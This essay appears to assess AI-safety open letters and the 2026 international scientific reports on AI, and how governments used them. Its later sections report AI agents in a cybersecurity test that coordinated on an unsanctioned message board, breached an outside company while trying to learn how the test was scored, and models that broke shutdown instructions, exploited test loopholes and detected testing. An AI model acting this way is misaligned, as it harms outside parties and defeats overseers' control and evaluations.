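
A common objection is that a long list of names shows how widely a statement has circulated, not how much its signatories know. The Center for AI Safety's labels support this. Its "AI Scientists" include a director of marketing science at Meta, while Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007, is listed under "Other Notable Figures". The Future of Life Institute verifies signatures by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review them, but these checks only establish that a signatory is real. Even that was difficult at first, since early versions of the pause letter's list included people who had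 not signed, among them Yann LeCun. Organisers can reply that creating common knowledge requires visible names more than proof of expertise, and that surveys are the place to look for a measure of expert opinion.

Critics also suspected the company chiefs of signing out of self-interest, since a warning that a product might end the world advertises its power, and strict rules might keep out smaller rivals. Altman gave them some evidence in May 2023, when he asked the US Senate for a licensing system and then said eight days later that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew. Because the statement did not mention regulation, signatories could easily support regulation in general while resisting a particular law. The academics who signed had no such product to sell, and their names alone would have been enough to make the statement's scientific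 point.

### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

The pause letter cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who objected to the letter within days. They argued that its talk of hypothetical powerful minds drew attention away from harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the concentration of power.

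In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make people less concerned about its immediate harms. In three survey experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits, and then rated their concern about various risks. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms. In every condition, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

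The experiments are large, and the researchers registered their plans in advance, so the results are good evidence that the public can worry about more than one thing at a time. They are weaker evidence about how ministers divide their limited time. Reading a few headlines takes no time away from anything else, whereas a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of hearings and a research funder has a fixed budget. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on committees or funders.

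The available examples are mixed on whether warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms. Sanders's data-centre bill quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", but most of its conditions concern jobs, energy and communities, so in this case the warning helped make the case for addressing present harms. The International AI Safety Report leaves bias, privacy and copyright to the UN Panel, which looks more like what Bender and Gebru feared.

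### The red lines that governments have not agreed

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was the first of these texts to set governments a deadline. It urges them to agree on "clear and verifiable" red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. Its supporters include over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people, of whom 15 have won a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 are former heads of state or ministers. The list also includes OpenAI's chief scientist, the Chinese developer Z.ai, the California senator Scott Wiener and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament.

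The campaign gives examples of possible red lines, such as AI control of nuclear launches, AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, mass surveillance and systems that replicate themselves without permission, but it endorses none of them and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. This avoids the overly broad wording of the IDAIS red lines from Beijing, but it also lets two governments welcome the call with entirely different prohibitions in mind.

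The organisers demanded an agreement by the end of 2026, but their own timetable would only have started treaty negotiations by then, even if every step had succeeded. They hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February and that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would define them further in July. Either a General Assembly resolution or a group of willing states would then open the negotiations.

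As of early December 2026, there is no international agreement of the kind the signatories demanded. The campaign's record of its first months lists six workshops in five countries and contact with diplomats from more than 20, but no government commitment. It reports that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, cyberattacks and children's safety, came up "independently" at every workshop. But the campaign convened the workshops, and its published examples cover most of the six areas, so the participants may have been less independent than that suggests.

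Senior UN officials were still asking for such limits in the autumn. In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). On 24 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of checking risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted a global framework for managing risk within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026), which would be almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

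The United States is the main obstacle. President Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, France chaired the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the meeting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Trump's summit with Xi Jinping that week ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly and colleagues note. The two governments did arrange an incident channel, but it does not prohibit anything.

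The campaign had little influence on the closest existing limits. Biden and Xi made their pledge on nuclear weapons in Lima ten months before the call, and the EU adopted its list of banned AI uses even earlier.

Governments talk about AI more than they did. The Center on International Cooperation reports that it came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the 2026 General Assembly, up from five in 2022. But ChatGPT was released in that period, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health database. Events like these give governments reason to discuss AI even without open letters.

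### The superintelligence statement and the bill to ban it

The Future of Life Institute's second famous text calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories are an unusually mixed group that includes Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist. The institute's website shows about 134,000 signatures. The objection that signatures only measure reach is weaker here, because public support is one of the two conditions for lifting the prohibition. But 134,000 people from around the world who chose to sign cannot show what the public thinks.

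The conditions are also hard to apply because the statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus, or whether a poll, an election or something else would show public support. Experts disagree so widely about the danger that the scientific condition might never be met, which would make a seemingly temporary ban permanent.

The official document that draws most directly on the statement is again Sanders's data-centre bill of March 2026, which quotes the statement's demand and both conditions and attributes them to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders. His office therefore knew the text six months before he and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but the later bill borrows little of the statement's wording.

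| | Superintelligence statement | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the ban | Until there is scientific consensus and public support | Permanent |
| What it covers | "Superintelligence", which the one-sentence demand does not define | AI that matches or exceeds people across many tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Scientists' role | Their consensus is needed to lift the ban | A board of experts advises a new federal agency |
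| Other advanced AI | Not mentioned | A pause until the agency has rules in place |
| Penalties | None | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" |

The bill's definition comes from a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The announcement by Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies on the July break-in and on promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop development if their safeguards fell behind. It does not mention the 2025 statement. These are more useful to a politician than a petition, because the companies cannot easily dismiss their own words. The statement probably helped make a ban respectable to propose, but the evidence does not show that the bill was based on it.

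Defining superintelligence in the bill exposed a difficulty that the statement had avoided. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Chatbots arguably already match people "across a broad range of domains". The sponsors could raise the threshold, but they would have to say by how much, and some of the statement's signatories would probably disagree with the answer. Congress has not passed either bill.

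### The Rome Declaration

The Rome Declaration is the least typical of these texts. According to Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, more than 200 people adopted it at the end of a conference near Rome from 14 to 16 July 2026. They included Nobel laureates, nuclear weapons specialists, religious leaders and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The conference was on papal property, two months after Pope Leo XIV published an encyclical on AI.

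The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's declaration, *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), runs to roughly 1,000 words and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems. It says that no organisation should begin fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor and halt it, and that AI developers should publish the principles that guide their models and be liable if the models depart from them. It also calls on governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible through shared verification.

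The longer text still leaves some demands unclear. For example, a nuclear power could sign a treaty against reckless integration of AI and call its own integration careful. The text also ties AI to the elimination of nuclear weapons, which the nuclear-armed states have resisted for decades, so a government that agrees with the section on self-improvement may still be unable to endorse the whole text.

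Clarke's account, published in September, mentions no government response. In it, Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network called the declaration a useful starting point and said that governments now had to turn its principles into rules. Guterres told the Security Council in November that only people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but that principle was already in the Lima pledge, made long before the conference.

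### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026 with 1,134 signatories, all of them at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The total later passed 1,300.

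The signatories ask for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

Seventy signatories gave their reasons in public comments, and these differ so much that the group would struggle to agree on a longer statement. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the present pace was dangerous. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well prepared. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted America to keep its lead, while Michael Thiessen of Google wanted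 to work with China. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the effort but wanted much more clarity about what pacing meant. Those who commented are not a random sample of the signatories.

The suspicion of self-interest is stronger here than in 2023, because the signatories all work for companies in the industry and ask nothing of those companies, which can keep building while they wait for Washington to act. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone only gives up ground to less careful rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. This explains why a company might not stop training new models by itself, but not why it could not publish more about how it uses AI in its own research, which would set it back far less. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI made a similar point when he signed, saying the country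 should start with stronger transparency about training and internal use.

There is also evidence that the signatories were not simply trying to help their employers. Of the original 1,134 signatories, 267 signed anonymously. Some may value their privacy, but people rarely hide their names when they expect their employer to approve. Tools that could control the pace of development would also limit their employers' business.

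The US government was already intervening in frontier AI when the statement appeared. Nolan reports that it had spent two months restricting some new models, with few published rules, and had forced Anthropic to suspend two of them for several weeks. According to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*, the signatories asked the government to build on existing work to monitor model releases. Later controls on releases would therefore be poor evidence that the statement had worked.

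Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that a week after the call came out, officials told a few companies that the government would not publish its new framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. That was a step away from the openness that international coordination would need. Trump's promise in September not to rein in AI was the closest thing to a public answer to the call. The talks with China that began the same month could in principle become the international effort the signatories requested, and the Institute for Progress recommends using them to prepare ways of verifying limits on rapid AI development. So far, the two governments have announced plans to discuss risks and report incidents, but no work on tools for pacing AI development.

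## International scientific reports and how governments use them

Mandated reports have governments' attention from the start because governments asked for them, whereas organisers of a public call have to win it. Two mandated reports on advanced AI appeared in 2026: the second edition of the International AI Safety Report in February and the UN Panel's preliminary report in July. Ministers wrote forewords to the first and attended a presentation of the second, but it is much harder to find a decision that either report changed.

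### How one panel led to another

Governments created the UN Panel on the advice of an earlier panel. In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and made seven proposals. The first two were a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The others included a network for training officials and researchers, and a global fund for countries that cannot afford computing power.

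World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact that same month and committed to both the panel and the dialogue. The final report came too late for negotiators to rely on, but the advisory body had published an interim report in December 2023, before most of the negotiation. The General Assembly then set the terms for both in resolution 79/325, adopted without a vote in August 2025. In its own report, the United Nations panel cites *Governing AI for Humanity* to explain why the UN should do this work. The timing and the citation suggest that the advisory body's advice had an effect.

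This advice was also easy to take because a scientific panel costs little, binds nobody and lets a government show concern without choosing a policy. The more expensive proposals have moved more slowly. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, a machine-generated transcript of the opening session in Geneva, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for the training network by July 2026. Guterres had not yet sent the Assembly his recommendations for the fund.

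The agreement broke down when the Assembly voted on the 40 members in February 2026. It appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The other 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

### What the two reports found

Bengio and colleagues report that AI improved quickly but unevenly in 2025. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet still had trouble counting objects in a picture or recovering from a small mistake in a long task. Much of the improvement came from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power to work out an answer. Criminals and groups linked to governments were using AI in real cyberattacks. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such measures remained voluntary.

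The International AI Safety Report describes three plausible paths for AI progress through 2030: it could slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate sharply. That assessment is honest but of little use to a finance minister. To make it more useful, the 2026 edition adds scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

The UN Panel covers many more topics, including AI's benefits. One of its best examples is a programme in India that used AI to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The programme saved thousands from preventable blindness because clinics were already in place to treat the people the software identified. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, but students who had relied on it did worse on a later test. A version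 that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127% and largely avoided this harm.

The panel concludes from both cases that access to AI does not guarantee a benefit, and it applies this to whole countries as well. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. A country without its own computing power or testing staff may be able to use AI but have little control over how it works. Translation software for Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has mistranslated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides".

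The panel lists AI's effect on jobs among the questions it cannot yet answer. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, but the two studies may also differ in ways unrelated to institutions.

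| | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel's report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI |
| Weekly users of AI | At least 700 million | Over a billion |
| Software tasks that AI agents can complete | About half an hour of a programmer's work, reliably | Length doubling every four to seven months |
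| Loss of control | Existing systems lack the capabilities to cause it | A growing risk, with no verdict on existing systems |
| Environment, privacy and bias | Left to others | Covered |
| Managing risk | One of three chapters | One of seven domains |

The two reports agree on most of the dangers they both cover. According to participants in a July 2026 meeting that Brookings summarised, their shared concerns include jobs, biological threats, personal autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks. Both groups of authors also think that developers' methods for measuring and reducing risk are inadequate. However, the UN Panel cites the safety report at least seven times, including for its claims that existing governance is insufficient and that the public has to rely on developers' goodwill, so the UN report is not fully independent confirmation of the safety report.

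The most useful difference between the two reports is on loss of control. In February the safety report said that existing systems could not cause it. The UN Panel writes that reliable methods of keeping control are lacking and that AI systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, but it does not indicate how close loss of control is.

### The evidence dilemma

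Both reports are organised around the evidence dilemma: a government can act too early, on weak evidence, or wait until it is too late.

Deciding when to introduce a safety rule is hard without good evidence about the risk. Suppose a rule costs a country $1 billion a year and would prevent an accident costing $50 billion. If the chance of the accident is 5% a year, waiting a year costs $2.5 billion on average, and the government should act now. If the chance is 1%, waiting costs only $0.5 billion, and the rule is not yet worth its price. The government does not have the evidence to tell which figure is right. Rules that produce evidence, such as a duty to report incidents, are easier to justify because they are cheap and would help to settle the question.

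The speed of the technology is not the only reason evidence on AI is slow to arrive. The UN Panel points out that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Models sometimes learn the answers to public tests during training. Many tests have become so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, are even harder to assess, particularly when several interact.

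The panel nevertheless calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It wants tests in realistic working environments, research into what happens inside models, and monitoring after release, similar to how regulators track medicines once patients are taking them. Developers have no agreed method for reporting how people use their systems without exposing private data, and they cannot monitor models that people have downloaded.

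### Publishing faster

Bengio's team and the UN Panel also try to shorten their own part of the delay. Bengio's team published two short updates in October and November 2025, between the annual editions. The UN Panel plans thematic briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether governance measures work. When AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the panel made that the subject of its first brief instead and published it by October, which a climate panel on a seven-year cycle could not have done.

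Another way to save time is to use research that has not yet been peer-reviewed. Of the first 50 references in the UN report, 13 are to preprints, and six more are to documents from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. This is hard to avoid, because a developer may have withdrawn a model by the time a journal article about it appears. But reliance on these sources matters most for the findings that attract the most attention. The panel's account of an AI model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, relies heavily on the company that built the model. Some outside support comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and separately described a large rise in the number of flaws it fixed with the model's help.

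Haste also leads to mistakes. The panel writes in the body of the report that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940, but the executive summary gives the figure as "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945" and omits the United States. The error is small, but the summary is the part officials are most likely to read. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026), which should leave more time for checking.

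### Two February findings, ten months later

Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. A chart in the UN report shows the length of such tasks doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024. If that rate had continued, the length would have grown from half an hour in February to about two and a quarter hours by December.

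By December 2026, leading agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not prove that progress has beaten the trend, because "often" is a lower standard than "reliably". But an official who still has the half-hour figure in mind will badly underestimate what an agent can do.

The February report's warning about testing has held up better. The report said that models were increasingly exploiting loopholes in their tests, so dangerous capabilities might go unnoticed before release. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation*, published by the evaluator METR in August 2026, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying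 mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The warning was right, and if anything too mild. It was mainly about the risk that a faulty test would miss a danger, but in this case the test itself led to an attack on an outside company. Governments would probably do better to rely on these reports' descriptions of problems than on their measurements, which go out of date sooner.

### What the summits took from the safety report

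Governments commissioned the safety report at the Bletchley summit, so later summits were the obvious place to use it. The first full edition came out in January 2025, less than two weeks before leaders met in Paris, but the Paris statement did not mention it. The statement was mainly about access, sustainability and the public interest. It also praised the earlier summits for their work on safety and reaffirmed the plan for a UN Panel, which did not yet exist.

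The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration. Britain, which is the government most closely involved in the report and supplies much of its secretariat, complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

At the New Delhi summit a year later, the report was more prominent in the proceedings than in the final declaration. In one of the report's forewords, a British minister had looked forward to the summit, "where this Report will be showcased". More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States, endorsed the declaration. It focused on spreading the benefits of AI, and its passage on security favoured voluntary industry measures. Neither summit's text adopted a specific finding from the report.

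France wanted investment and India wanted wider access to AI, so neither host had reason to let a report on risk set its summit's agenda. A summit text also needs the consent of dozens of governments, some of which attend to promote their AI industries. The report may still have informed what officials said in private, but there is no good record of that.

### Laws and regulators

The best evidence that a government has used the International AI Safety Report comes from California, where it influenced the frontier AI law, SB 53, mainly through the state's own expert report. Participants in the Brookings meeting said the law's incident-reporting rules draw on both reports. They also said California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, so ideas from the international report may be spreading between states.

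The report offers no policy advice. A group of local experts used it as a reference work and drew the policy conclusions themselves. This kind of influence is slow to trace, but it may be how policy-neutral reports normally affect laws.

More surprisingly, participants in the same meeting said that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks) appear in Chinese AI law and now guide efforts to track those risks. If so, the report has given American and Chinese officials some common vocabulary. But Brookings did not name the speakers or identify the law in its summary. Shared categories are also weaker evidence of the report's influence than a citation would be, because "misuse" and "malfunction" are fairly obvious ways to sort the dangers of any machine.

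European officials have been quicker to praise the science than to act on it. According to Brookings, the EU's representative in Geneva called for trustworthy science from an independent source and warned against competition that lowers standards. The same summer, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. The two positions are compatible, because most of those rules concern AI in fields such as hiring and credit, not the frontier AI risks that the safety report covers. Still, the delay went ahead even though the report emphasises how far governance has fallen behind.

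### What states did with the UN report in Geneva

The UN Panel presented its report to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 July 2026, five days after publishing it. Delegations came from 163 countries and included over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, told them that the findings were the minimum that all 40 members agreed on, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

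The members would not recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise their evidence. Bengio repeated this in his speech, then told the delegates that the present path was "seriously dangerous" and that governments needed to wake up. He closed the session by asking them to act. The co-chairs were speaking for themselves, and their audience would have found it odd if two people so worried had only presented statistics. But listeners may not remember which statements came from the report and which came from its co-chair.

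The transcript records speeches that morning by 29 governments and groups of governments. Only five referred to the report. A sixth speaker, from Kenya, thanked Guterres for convening the panel. Many ministers had probably brought speeches that their staff wrote before the report came out, and most had only three minutes to speak.

Those who did use the report found support in it for what they already wanted. Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the report confirmed concerns the bloc had raised all along. She then asked for training, finance and technology. Spain's minister used the report to argue for immediate governance, with independent evaluation and shared standards. Luxembourg's prime minister called it useful for making the right choices. Algeria's minister took note of it "with appreciation" and then asked for measurable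 progress.

Lesotho's deputy prime minister praised the panel's approach and asked for open models, which poorer countries can adapt to their own needs. China's minister called open-source AI an asset for all humanity. The panel sees these advantages too, but neither speaker repeated its warning that developers can do almost nothing to stop people from misusing a model's weights after releasing them.

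Guterres made the most direct use of the findings. He condensed them into three warnings, about speed, power and truth, and then proposed measures, which the panel could not do. One was a child safety pledge, under which companies would test any system that children can use, prevent sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to a person who can help. The report gave strong evidence for this, including an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. He launched another proposal, on the environmental impact of AI, in June, before the panel published its report, so the report can only have supported an existing plan.

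The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the dialogue, later published a summary. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": the promise of AI for development, the divide between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. The first includes a call to build "capacity, not access alone", which is close to the panel's main argument and to what developing countries had been asking for all along. Governments had ranked help with building capacity first in the consultations before the meeting.

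None of the four areas deals specifically with loss of control or independent testing of frontier models, which were among the panel's gravest concerns. Guterres had also asked for common testing methods in his opening speech. However, several participants in the Brookings meeting thought the report had widened the UN's discussion from development to include safety and security. Delegates may have discussed these subjects without agreeing on them.

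### Why the United States opposed the UN Panel

The United States declined to back the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio confirmed to TIME that February. He said that American officials had commented on earlier versions. The US government had nominated an adviser for the 2025 edition, and it gave no public reason for the change. The decision had little effect on the content, because the report does not represent the views of the governments that support it and American researchers still wrote much of it. The political effect was larger, because the country whose companies build most frontier models no longer supports the main scientific account of their risks.

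American officials objected more openly to the UN Panel. When the General Assembly voted in February, the US delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The administration also argues that international control would slow innovation. It sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva, where her remarks emphasised adoption, economic growth and liberty.

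The first objection fails if taken literally, because the panel has no power to dictate to companies or governments, and the Assembly told it not to prescribe policy. The more reasonable worry is that a UN body will tend to find reasons for more UN activity. The report provides some evidence for this, since the panel suggests that Guterres's proposed fund may help poorer countries and that the UN could host talks between governments and developers.

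The worry about authoritarian influence is harder to assess. Two of the 40 members are Chinese and one is Russian. When Song Haitao, one of the Chinese members, presented his group's findings in Geneva, he cited China's cooperation with the UN as an example of help for developing countries. He sounded more like a government official than a scientist. The written report does not repeat the claim, and if the other members kept it out, the panel worked as it should.

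The US administration wants evidence about frontier AI, as long as it controls the process. Under an executive order of June 2026, officials use a classified procedure to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release. A separate federal centre has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The US government may therefore know more about the newest models than either panel does. Other countries rely on what the US government or the companies decide to publish.

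### Does AI need its own IPCC?

People proposed an "IPCC for AI" well before the UN Panel existed. In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an international panel on AI safety modelled on the IPCC. The model is attractive because governments that disagree about climate policy mostly accept the same account of the science, and they have lacked a similar shared account of AI.

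The IPCC's greatest successes came when governments had already arranged to use its work. At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, governments asked it to study warming of 1.5°C. In 2018 it reported that limiting warming to that level would require global carbon dioxide emissions to reach net zero around 2050. Britain's official climate advisers relied on this finding in their advice, and in 2019 Parliament made net zero by 2050 a legal target.

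An AI panel has none of these advantages yet. There is no AI treaty that needs regular scientific input, and neither report contains a figure comparable to 1.5°C. Few countries have official advisers with a legal duty to turn the findings into national policy. Governments would lack a routine for acting on even a perfect report from the UN Panel. The IPCC had these advantages and still did not stop global emissions from rising.

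#### Access to company data

AI researchers depend on the companies they study far more than climate scientists, who can measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the UN Panel. A panel that reviews only published work will therefore miss unpublished test results, near misses and how companies use AI in their own research.

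If a panel had more access to developers' information, members from 37 countries, some of them rivals, would have to protect trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. They could not show readers the basis for their conclusions, and companies might reasonably refuse to cooperate. Participants in the Brookings meeting suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only institutions and evaluators. A panel could then use evaluators' published conclusions without handling the secrets, if the evaluators were independent enough to publish bad news.

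#### Speed and legitimacy

The IPCC takes years to produce a report because thousands of scientists comment on its drafts and governments approve each line of the summary, but this process makes its findings more widely accepted. The UN Panel has given up government approval so that it can publish each year, and it draws its legitimacy from its General Assembly mandate and the varied nationalities of its members. The International AI Safety Report has a narrower base but more freedom to choose its subject and timing.

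More government involvement would probably not have satisfied Washington. The United States helps approve IPCC reports, yet some of its administrations have rejected their conclusions. It also voted against the UN Panel's members before they had published anything. An AI panel that waited for every major power to agree would probably publish outdated findings.

#### One report or several

In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment suggested two reports, a broad UN-led one on AI's opportunities and risks and an independent one on the risks of advanced AI. This is more or less what has happened since Bengio's team narrowed the safety report's scope. Governments can consult the UN report on questions such as how AI affects schools, while regulators writing tests for dangerous capabilities can use the safety report.

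A single body would save scarce experts from writing similar chapters twice, and officials would have only one document to read. But with two, if governments cut the UN Panel's funds or pressed it to avoid a subject, the safety report could continue, and the reverse is also true. Each report can also expose mistakes in the other, though this would work better if they had different leaders and cited each other less. For now two reports seem better than one, and the case for a third is weak unless it would add evidence that the other two cannot get.

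Some participants whose views Brookings summarised doubted that the UN would produce much without cooperation between the United States and China. One thought it could coordinate existing organisations instead of creating new rules. Even that would require regular meetings. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when the panel is due to present its first full report. The panel's members have three-year terms, but the Assembly has not yet authorised any meetings after that for the governments meant to use their work.
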